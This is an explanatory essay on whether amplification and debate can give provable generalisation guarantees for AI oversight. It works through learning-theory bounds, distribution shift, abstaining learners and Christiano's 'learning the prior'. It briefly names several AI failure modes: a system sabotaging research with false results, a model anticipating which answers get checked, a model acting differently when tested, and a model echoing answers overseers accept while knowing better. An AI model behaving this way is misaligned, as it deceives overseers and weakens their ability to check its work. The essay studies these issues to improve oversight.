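# Generalisation guarantees for amplification and debate-based oversight

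## The question and the ideas it rests on

Amplification and debate are two proposed methods for judging the work of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. In both, AI systems help a human make judgements, which are then used to train a model. A generalisation guarantee for such a model would be a proven limit on how often it errs on questions that nobody has checked.

Suppose that a model has answered a million research questions for the company that built it. The company's staff, working with AI assistants, have time to check three thousand of the answers, and they find thirty wrong. They now have to estimate how many of the other 997,000 are wrong. The obvious estimate is one per cent, or about ten thousand. This may be accurate, but it would be unreliable if the staff picked the answers that were easiest to check, or if the assistants' explanations led them to accept mistakes.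 It would also be a poor guide to next month's questions if those concern something new. Even if one per cent is correct, the ten thousand errors could all be harmless, or they could include one that ruins a project.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case, in which an imagined system does AI research inside an AI company. Staff send questions into a data centre with no outside connection, the system works there for perhaps twelve hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper. The worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument is essentially statistical, in that training by debate should keep the share of bad outputs below some bound ε, and the setting should be able to tolerate errors at that rate.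 They do not think anyone can make this argument strongly yet.

In training, a developer adjusts a model on examples until its answers come close to the intended ones. The developer usually keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them only to measure error. These form the held-out set, also called the validation set. Deployment is the period in which people use the model's answers. A distribution assigns each possible input its probability of occurring, and a distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in deployment. A shift can occur because a company buys new hardware and the training data contains nothing like the questions about it. It can also result from the model's own success, as when staff come to trust it and ask it harder questions. Standard learning theory derives its bounds by assuming that there is no shift. It assumes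 that inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution.

### Averages and worst cases

An average-case guarantee bounds the share of answers that are wrong. A share has to be a share of something, and the literature uses more than one total. Write err(x) = 1 if the model's answer to input x is wrong, and err(x) = 0 if it is right. Then the average may run

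- over a distribution D: the expected value of err(x), for an input x from D, is at most ε. This covers questions that nobody has asked yet, provided that they come from D too.
- over a fixed batch of N answers: (err(x₁) + … + err(x_N)) / N is at most ε. The million questions already exist, so the statement needs no assumption about where they came from.
- over time: the same average taken over T successive decisions, where the inputs, and the model itself, may change from one decision to the next.

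A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including the rarest. It requires that err(x) = 0 for all x, or at least that no x gets a disastrous answer. An average-case guarantee is much weaker. An error rate of one in a thousand allows a thousand wrong answers in a million, with no limit on how bad each one is, and all of them could be about one subject, such as the security of the data centre.

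The kind of guarantee needed depends on how much harm a single answer can do. Buhl and colleagues borrow a distinction from Paul Christiano, who came up with amplification. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions cannot do much harm, so only average behaviour matters. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of the worst actions is enough to cause a catastrophe. Their sketch is mainly about low-stakes settings. They argue that the sealed data centre is one, partly because the company resets it after each run, which limits how many actions the system can coordinate.

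### Why the checkers need help

Developers commonly align language models with people's wishes using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that human raters prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. But if a second model flags a few lines as flawed, a person can quickly judge whether they are.

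Using AI to extend the reach of human judgement is generally called amplified oversight, or scalable oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the ideal as feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the model's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists debate and amplification among several mechanisms for getting closer to that ideal, along with AI critics that point out mistakes.

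### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. One person's judgement of the designs may be far from the best possible, and data on how such systems fare in the long run arrive only after a ten-year delay. But the person can probably name smaller questions whose answers would help. Amplification builds on that:

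1. A human expert, H, splits the question into subquestions. Which design is more useful? Which costs more? What could go wrong with each?
2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the subquestions.
3. H reads the subanswers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the answer that H reached with the copies' help.
5. The process repeats with the improved X.

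X starts by answering at random, so it first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The collaboration can be inefficient, as long as H and the copies of X together do somewhat better than one copy alone, because X then still has something to learn. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering a question with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

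The repetition forms a tree when written out in full. The first model imitates a person working on small tasks, the next imitates a person who can hand such tasks to the first model, and so on. The ideal case is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", in which a human consults copies of the same human, who consult further copies, without end. Even a finite version is too big to run. If each person asks five subquestions, the tenth level down has 5¹⁰ people, nearly ten million. Amplification never builds this tree. Each step uses one human and a few calls to the model, which stands in for everyone further down. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the trained agent approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

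Any guarantee depends on how good that approximation is, and two details of the proposal affect it. First, the training questions must cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, since X has to answer both. Second, the training target keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues save human time by training a second model to predict what H would do, but this model needs constant updating because H's decisions depend on X's subanswers, and X changes throughout training. Amplification therefore introduces some distribution shift during training, before any deployment.

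Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, rather than realistic tasks like transit planning. A hand-coded program took the place of H. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. This is encouraging about how much human time the method would need, but it is no evidence that people can split up real questions. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still counted iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

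### Debate

In the proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the human's helpers are each other's opponents. A debate goes like this:

1. Two agents, typically two copies of one model, receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, for their own answer or against the other one, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
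4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training reinforces whatever won.

Their example is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until the dispute comes down to a point that the judge can settle. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, rather than a full comparison of the two places, because the agents have done the searching.

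The judge may be a human or, because human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate human verdicts. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from the first step. A single debate is weak evidence by itself. Beth Barnes, then an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between human players, explained on the podcast AXRP that a win counts as evidence only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. Correct answers should come from long training in which a debater who misses a good criticism loses. Barnes also said that amplification imitates every part of the tree of questions and subquestions, whereas in debate two models that have already worked through such a tree follow a single path down it to something a human can check.

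The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They also say that they did not design debate to solve robustness and distribution shift, and that they expect it to need other methods alongside it. Sound verdicts on the questions that came up in training don't guarantee that the trained model will answer other questions correctly.

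### The reference answer

For most of the million research questions, nobody knows the true answer, so the staff have to check the model's answer against the one a chosen procedure would give. This reference answer could come from a person given a week to work on the question, a person helped by copies of the model, or a judge at the end of a debate. HCH could fill this role in theory, but nobody can compute it. A human with access to the current model is a standard people can apply in practice, but it depends partly on the model being tested.

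A model's answer can match the reference answer and still be wrong, because the reference answer may be wrong. Suppose each question has one right answer, the model departs from the reference answer on a share m of the questions, and the reference answer is wrong on a share h. Whenever the model is wrong, either it departed from the reference answer or the reference answer was also wrong, so the model errs on at most m + h of the questions. If m is 1 per cent and h is 4 per cent, the model's true error rate is between 3 and 5 per cent. More checks of the same kind can estimate m as precisely as anyone likes, but they neither measure nor reduce h, because each check applies the same fallible procedure.

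There are good reasons to expect h to be above zero. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. AI help can worsen people's judgments as well as improve them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns of over-reliance, where a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation defers to the assistant. Barnes accepted on AXRP that an argument can convince people without being valid. She thought better debate rules could fix many of the obvious problems, but she still wasn't confident that it would all work out.

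For some questions it is unclear what h would measure. Choosing between transit designs, for example, means weighing costs against benefits to different groups, and Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgements from how H combines the subanswers. In such cases the reference answer partly defines what a good answer is. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding questions of value from their system's domain.

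### What a guarantee needs

The question took its present form in July 2020. In the essay "Learning the prior", Christiano proposed getting human answers for some of the inputs on which people would use a model, so that the model would only have to generalise to other inputs of the same kind. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that month that the proposal was valuable because any of the model's answers could be checked against a human one, a property he called verifiability.

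A bound on the errors among the million answers then depends on the following links, in this order:

1. The sample. The inputs that people check have to be representative of those they do not check, which is what the i.i.d. assumption supplies when it holds.
2. The human answer. People need a way to reach a reference answer for each input that comes up in deployment, including the new and difficult ones.
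3. The random check. Chance has to decide which answers people compare with the reference answer, and the model must not be able to predict the choice.
4. The soundness of the check. Amplification or debate has to expose wrong answers even when the flaw is hard to find.
5. Learning from verdicts. Training on the judge's decisions has to yield a model that really does well by them, and does not avoid strategies that would have earned more reward.
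6. Retraining. As the inputs change, new training has to keep the error rate from drifting upwards.
7. Rare failures. Something other than sampling has to deal with errors that are too infrequent, or too well placed, to turn up among three thousand checks.

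## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees and where it stops

Learning theory has two ways to bound a model's error on unchecked inputs, and people often confuse them. The first starts with the model's training error and adds a penalty for the number of different models that training could have produced. The second uses the error on a held-out set and needs no such penalty. Both assume i.i.d. inputs, but for a large neural network the first bound is usually too loose to be informative, while the second is useful.

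### One model, fixed in advance

Both bounds start from a calculation about a single model, fixed before the sample is drawn. Let p be the model's true error rate over the distribution D, and suppose it gets k of n examples x₁, …, xₙ wrong, where the examples are drawn independently from D. If k/n falls well below p, the model looks better than it is. To find how often k/n falls at least some margin t below p, let Zᵢ = p − err(xᵢ), which has mean zero and stays within a range of length 1. We then need the probability that the sum of the Zᵢ is at least nt.

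1. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(s(Z₁ + … + Zₙ))].
2. Because the examples are independent, the expectation on the right is the product of n separate expectations, E[e^(sZᵢ)].
3. By a standard lemma, each of these is at most e^(s²/8), since Zᵢ has mean zero and range 1.
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(−snt + ns²/8). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).

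The result is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Step 2 requires independence. Identical distribution matters because p must be the same for every example in the sample and for later inputs.

### Bounds from training error

The same calculation fails for training error, because training chooses the model after seeing the examples, and chooses it for doing well on them. A model that memorises its examples has no training error and may be wrong about everything else. The usual repair is to make the bound hold for every model in the class H at once. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by t or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, |H| · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives the finite-class bound:

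true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This works well for a small class. With a million possible models, 3,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 5.3 percentage points. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. Even with no training error, the bound stays above 1, the highest possible error rate, until n passes 5.5 billion. Bringing it down to 1 per cent would take about 55 trillion examples. Those examples would also have to be independent, and the words of a single document are not. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a standard bound for text has to count whole documents, and that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

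A bound is vacuous if the error it guarantees is no lower than that of random guessing. To get non-vacuous bounds for large models, researchers replace the size of the model class with the length of a model's description. They fix a prior P over models before seeing the data, and replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). If P gives every model the same weight, this is the finite-class bound again. If P favours models that compress well, the term is roughly C · ln 2 for a model that compresses to C bits. The compression has to be severe, because with 3,000 examples, keeping the bound's penalty to ten percentage points allows only about 82 bits, or ten characters of text.

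One way to relax this is to treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a data point instead of each document. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used a technique for dependent data to bound the error in predicting the next token for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the LLaMA2 bounds hold for versions compressed to 2 bits per parameter, and not necessarily for the originals. According to Finzi and colleagues, the bounded error is an average over contexts already in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh, so the bounds don't limit the error on new documents.

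The bounds are also loose. In a typical case worked through by Finzi and colleagues, the bound is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, while uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11 (a nat is 1.44 bits). They show that the gap should shrink as models grow, if training data grows in proportion. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, against 17.97. The measured losses were 7.37 and about 6.4 bits, roughly half the bounds.

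The bound closest to amplification and debate concerns whether whole answers are right. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding answers that an automatic check accepts, such as a program that passes its tests. Their prior starts from the model before this training, so only the change has to be compressed. They first trained a teacher in the ordinary way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The size of the penalty implies that the change fits in less than a kilobyte. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy and beat the original model's accuracy by 9–51 per cent.

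This is an advance on bounds for token prediction, but it required between 440,000 and 2.5 million examples with automatically checkable answers. The bound also applies only to the student, which kept 84–97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with a more common method that adjusts more parameters, the bound was vacuous in every version. It is not known whether such compression would work for much larger models without losing too much accuracy.

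### Bounds from held-out error

A held-out set avoids all this because training never uses it. The model is already fixed when the developer scores it on those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the margin doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues note that if their own bound is computed on separate labelled data that played no part in choosing the model, the compression penalty drops out and only a Hoeffding term remains. With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 / 6,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, which is tighter than their bound and needs less than a hundredth of the examples.

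Even this margin is too cautious for a good model. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover a model that errs half the time, whose score varies much more from sample to sample than that of a model that errs once in a hundred. The exact probabilities for the number of errors do better, and they are simplest when the model makes no errors at all. A model with true error rate p gets through n independent examples without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

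p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is very nearly 3. For n = 3,000 the upper limit is 0.1 per cent. To get a margin that small from Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million examples. The table gives upper limits at 95 per cent confidence for three results on a held-out set of 3,000.

| Errors seen | Observed rate | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
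| 30 | 1% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 10% | 12.2% | 10.9% |

The 95 per cent figure means that if the true error rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no errors. It is not the probability that this model's error rate is 0.1 per cent or lower, which would also depend on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

The guarantee weakens if developers keep reusing the held-out set. If they train a hundred candidate models and keep the one with the best held-out score, they have used the sample to choose a model. The finite-class bound then applies again with |H| = 100, which raises the margin from 2.2 to 3.6 points. If they also design new models in response to the scores, the held-out set gradually becomes training data. For a model trained by amplification or debate, the bound also covers only differences from the reference answer.

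Training examples can come from anywhere. Only the held-out inputs and the inputs the model receives in use have to share a distribution, so a developer might do better to draw the held-out inputs from live questions, as a later section describes. The model also has to behave the same way on both, and a model that can tell a test from real use might not.

### Where good performance comes from

Neither bound explains why a model should do well on new inputs. Suppose there are a million possible yes-or-no questions, and a learner sees the right answers to 3,000 of them, chosen at random. If every way of answering the other 997,000 were equally likely, each unseen answer would be a fair coin toss, regardless of what the learner had seen. Every learner would then get half of the unseen questions wrong on average. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, and it applies even when the i.i.d.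 assumption holds. Real learners do better because they have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, called inductive biases, and the world contains many of the patterns they prefer. A held-out set can measure how well these biases fit the problem, but it can't improve the fit.

A learner's biases matter in practice because they determine what the model does with inputs that D hardly ever produces, and a score on inputs from D provides very little evidence about that behaviour. The biases matter little as long as inputs keep coming from D, because a learner with unsuitable ones would score about 50 per cent on the held-out set and nobody would deploy it.

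Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a very small language. Each sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, so it obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. They trained a network on such sentences, then gave it openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and never occur in training. The network still completed 43.7 per cent of them so that the numbers matched. They also trained two other networks, adding examples meant to discourage or encourage this behaviour. All three reached the same minimal test loss, so further testing on ordinary sentences would not have separated them, but they differed widely in how often they kept to the matching rule.

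### When the inputs change

Inputs change in practice. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the same hospital. He argues that such change is inevitable for systems deployed in the real world, because nobody can cover every situation in training and some situations don't exist yet.

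The crudest bound on the error rate under a new distribution is the old error rate plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If it is 0.3, the error rate can rise by at most 30 percentage points. But the distance is 1 whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common, even if the inputs differ only in ways that have nothing to do with the answers.

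The best-known refinement, from Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2010, counts only differences that matter to a chosen class F of functions. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives one standard form of this kind of bound:

error on D′ ≤ error on D + disc + λ.

Here disc, the discrepancy, is the largest increase, over all f in F, in how often the model h disagrees with f on the new inputs compared with the old ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on D and D′ that any single function in F achieves. For the proof, let f* be the function that achieves λ.

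1. Wherever h is wrong on D′, either h disagrees with f* or f* is wrong too. So the error of h on D′ is at most its rate of disagreement with f* on D′, plus the error of f* on D′.
2. By the definition of disc, h disagrees with f* on D′ at most disc more often than on D.
3. On D, h and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors on D. The two errors of f* add up to λ.

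A developer can measure the error on D from old labels and estimate disc from unlabelled inputs, although computing disc can be extremely slow. Estimating λ generally requires labels from D′. Suppose a company buys new hardware, and staff start asking the company's research model whether certain programs will run correctly on the new hardware. Patterns learned from the old hardware might still hold, or they might be reversed. The questions and the old labelled examples are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these must give the same answers in both, and any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

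Choosing a different F doesn't help. If F is too simple to treat the new hardware as an exception, λ is small in one case and large in the other. If F is rich enough to fit both cases, λ can be zero in both, but disc rises towards 1 because F also contains functions that agree with the model on every old question and disagree with it on every new one.

Stavropoulos has since tightened the bound. The earlier bound includes the model's error on D, even when that error is the lowest available in F. He shows that a different training objective removes this term and leaves only disc + λ, plus an arbitrarily small amount. The saving is at most λ, because λ already includes the error of one function on D. In the worst case, λ itself is unavoidable.

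### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Without labels from D′, a learner can still have a guarantee if it may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first such result for arbitrary changes in the inputs. Their learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a model h on the labelled examples.
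2. It searches the class for another function that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree, and searches again among the remaining inputs.
4. It stops when no such function is left, and answers the remaining inputs with h.

This works because the true function belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, the true function would itself be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. The argument doesn't depend on where the test inputs came from, and one version holds even if an adversary picks them with full knowledge of h.

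Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers wrongly on at most 2ε of the new distribution and refuses at most ε of the old one, where

ε = √( 8d · ln(2n) / n ) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 3,000, ε is about 0.5, so the limit on wrong answers is close to 100 per cent. Getting ε down to 0.05 takes about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Some of this cost is unavoidable, since they also prove that for some classes no learner can beat the order of √(d/n). Without a shift the rate is about d/n. For large neural networks the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and this bound becomes as empty as the finite-class one.

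The guarantee also requires the true function to belong to the class and to apply unchanged to the new inputs, which amounts to assuming that λ is zero. If the best function in the class instead errs at a rate η on both distributions, no method can in general keep the combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η, so an η of 1 per cent can mean a combined rate of roughly 10 per cent. There is also no fixed limit on refusals among the new inputs, and the learner may refuse all of them if the new distribution has nothing in common with the old one.

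The search in step 2 can also be too slow, because it relies on finding the best-fitting function in the class, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. To avoid this problem, Adam Klivans and co-authors proposed testable learning with distribution shift. A testable learner may reject the whole set of test inputs, but if it accepts, it must guarantee low error on them. It must also accept whenever D′ equals D, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

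*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when nothing is known about the training distribution, rejecting a whole set of inputs is not much easier than picking out the unfamiliar ones. When a testable learner rejects, it has detected some difference between the training and test inputs. The paper's method extracts a weak signal about individual inputs from that difference and amplifies it until it can sort them one by one. The known difficulties of abstention therefore also apply to testable learning. Even for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, an efficient method would solve a learning problem that has been open for decades and that many researchers think is intractable.

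Efficient methods therefore need assumptions about the training distribution, though not about the new one. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast abstaining learner for combinations of any fixed number of halfspaces, if the training inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient testable learners for neural networks. Their running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of a standard kind and suitably bounded training inputs, but the time bounds for deeper networks grow steeply with depth. Language models have many layers, and nobody knows a formula for the distribution of their training text. When these methods allow for imperfect labels,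 λ returns to the error bound. Most recently, Stavropoulos proves that under a strengthened definition of testable learning, a broad family of algorithms needs time of at least d^(c/ε), for some constant c, to learn halfspaces in d dimensions to within ε of the target, even when the training inputs follow a bell curve.

More labels can remove some of this difficulty. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can abstain efficiently for halfspaces, with no assumptions about the training or test distribution, if it can choose which training inputs to have labelled before it sees the test set.

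In practice, developers detect unfamiliar inputs with methods that have no guarantee. Plaut describes his group's experiment with a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall. The group let the agent ask a mentor to take over and compared rules for when it should ask. Two of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random. A simple rule, to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, did better. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

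With a perfect detector, the company's model would recognise and decline every question about the new hardware. The staff could rely on it for questions about the old hardware, but they would still have to answer those about the new hardware themselves.

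## Getting human answers for the inputs met in deployment

Since the staff have to answer questions about the new hardware themselves, they could answer a random selection and train the model on the results. The model would then learn from the same kind of question it goes on to answer, so nobody would have to rely on it to extend its old patterns correctly. The staff would instead have to judge how everything known about the old hardware applies to the new, and that evidence might include billions of test results, far more than anyone can read. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to put such evidence into a form that people can use.

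### Moving the generalisation to people

Christiano starts with a dataset D of pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y its known outcome, and a set D* of questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* might contain questions about the coming years that matter for planning.

The usual approach fits a network to D and applies it to D*, where its answers depend on its inductive biases. Christiano describes these biases as an implicit prior, meaning a set of expectations that the learner has before it sees any data. His complaint is that they are nowhere near the beliefs of a sensible person who had studied D. He wants people's expectations to decide what carries over from D to D*, and he gets there in three steps:

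1. If D and D* are both small, a person reads all of D, learns what it has to teach, and forecasts every question in D*. This needs no machine learning.
2. If D* is large but D is still readable, people forecast a random selection of questions from D*. A model f learns to predict their forecasts and then answers the rest of D*.
3. If D is too large to read, an optimiser searches for a short text Z of background assumptions that captures the lessons of D. People take Z as true when they make their forecasts for the random selection, and a model learns from those forecasts as before.

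A commenter on the essay asked whether the second step only pushes the problem back, since the model that predicts human forecasts has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many examples from D* as they like, and that neural networks do well when new questions come from the same source as the training questions. The network's biases still affect some of its answers, but developers can now use a held-out set of human forecasts to measure how often its answers differ from what people would have said.

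Christiano conceded that this bounds only average quality and that failures too rare to appear in training can remain. He also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool it. His proposal deals with the shift from D to D*, but the model can still go wrong on inputs unlike any in D or D*.

### How the optimiser chooses Z

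In the third step, people supply two kinds of judgement. Prior(Z) is the probability they would give Z before seeing any of D. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give outcome y for question x if everything in Z were true. The optimiser looks for the text Z* that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D. The formula is Bayes' rule in another form:

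1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) times the probability of all the outcomes in D given Z.
2. If one outcome has no bearing on another once Z is known, the probability of all the outcomes is the product of the separate terms P(y | x, Z).
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The constant of proportionality is the same for every Z, so it has no effect on which Z comes out highest.

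Z* is therefore the text that a person would find most probable if they could read all of D. In practice, they consider only one example at a time, and a machine adds up the results. The text can include ranges instead of single values, such as a range for a growth rate, and Christiano prefers to think of Z as a whole state of uncertainty. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) observes that the procedures written down so far still seem to pick a single most probable Z.

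Scoring many candidate texts against billions of examples would take far too many human judgements, so networks learn to predict those judgements as well. This creates another small shift, because the search favours texts that the networks score too highly. To address this, Christiano proposes continuing to train f on the current version of Z, with questions from both D and D*.

Another commenter worried that f might store facts about D internally, where nobody could inspect them. Christiano answered that training does not reward this, because f is trained to predict the forecast a person would make given Z rather than the outcomes in D. Any fact that helps predict those outcomes has to go into Z, where a person can read it.

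### Forecasting COVID cases

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested a simple case. D is the number of new COVID cases on each of the last 14 days, and D* is the number on each of the next 14. Z might be the claim that the number of new cases on any day will be exp(0.1 × days since 17 February), so cases double about once a week. If D covers 18 to 31 March 2020, Z implies about 20 new cases on the first day and 74 on the last. For D*, it implies a rise from 81 on 1 April to 299 on 14 April.

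Some invented probabilities show how the optimiser could arrive at this Z. Suppose a person gives steady exponential growth a prior probability of one in a thousand. Because reports are noisy, they would give the number reported on a typical day a probability of one in twenty if growth were exponential. A rival text lists the 14 reported numbers. It fits D perfectly, but if each number had a prior probability of one in 100, the prior for the whole list is one in 100^14. In a third text, cases grow exponentially until 31 March and then stop, and the person gives this a prior of one in a million.

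| Candidate for Z | log Prior(Z) | Fit to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth throughout | −7 | −42 | −49 |
| Exponential growth until 31 March, then no cases | −14 | −42 | −56 |
| A list of the 14 reported numbers | −64 | 0 | −64 |

Exponential growth wins. The comparison between the first two rows matters most for generalisation, because both texts fit the March data equally well but make completely different forecasts for April. More data from March could not separate them, but the person's prior does. With a network trained only on D, the choice would depend on the network's own biases.

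People also forecast some of the April days, taking Z as true, and the model learns to reproduce those forecasts. The April days are assigned at random to people or to the model, so the two groups are i.i.d. in the ordinary sense, although whether a model could still tell them apart is disputed. People get from March to April by judging which assumptions are plausible and working out what they imply, because no random draw connects the two months. People could forecast all 14 days by hand, but the same task across 3,000 districts would have 42,000 questions, of which they might forecast a few thousand.

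But if a lockdown slowed the epidemic in April, anyone relying on this Z would predict far too many cases, and so would a model trained to agree with them. In the first section's terms, the model's disagreement rate m would be near zero while the error rate h of the reference answers was high.

### Huskies on grass

Barnes (2021) presented a simplified version of the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. In imitative generalisation, as she calls it, the network imitates and people do the generalising. In her example, people label dog photographs by breed. They know what a breed is but can't identify all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled set D stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled set D* stand on grass.

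Two rules fit D equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a husky is any picture with a lot of white in its lower half. A network might well learn the second. A person would find it absurd even if they had never heard of huskies, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog. If the score includes human judgements of plausibility, Z should end up describing the dog. The labellers then use that description to label some of the photographs in D*, and a final model learns to label the rest.

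Barnes also wants this because a model with more information than its overseers might learn from their feedback to give the answer a person would give, even where its information shows that answer to be wrong. Imitative generalisation is meant to improve the human answers themselves by teaching people what can be learned from the data, so that the model has better answers to copy.

Barnes says the network must be good enough to learn human judgements from plenty of i.i.d. examples. Otherwise, its own way of generalising will partly determine the answers. The method is also pointless where people can look through D and take notes. It becomes useful when the patterns are too complicated for that, but then they may also be hard to put into words. Barnes doubts that anyone could write instructions for protein folding that a person could follow. Searching through long texts is also difficult,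 because the small numerical adjustments that train a network can't improve a text. She suggests that people could propose candidate descriptions and a model could learn to generate more like them.

Neither Christiano's essay nor Barnes's reports an experiment that supports this, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds only theory. Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In her 2021 interview with Filan, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, she said that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although hopelessly impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. Researchers could turn the husky example into a small test. They would give labellers a machine-chosen description, ask them to label photographs of huskies on grass, and compare their accuracy with that of a network trained only on huskies in snow. A good result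 would support the method only for descriptions that people can read, and most of the difficulty is in handling unreadable ones.

### When Z is too long to read

A person with a few pages of notes is unlikely to forecast as well as a network that has learned from billions of examples. Christiano admits that the person with notes wouldn't even match someone who had spent years practising on D. If human answers are much worse than the network's, developers will be tempted to use the network directly and give up the guarantee.

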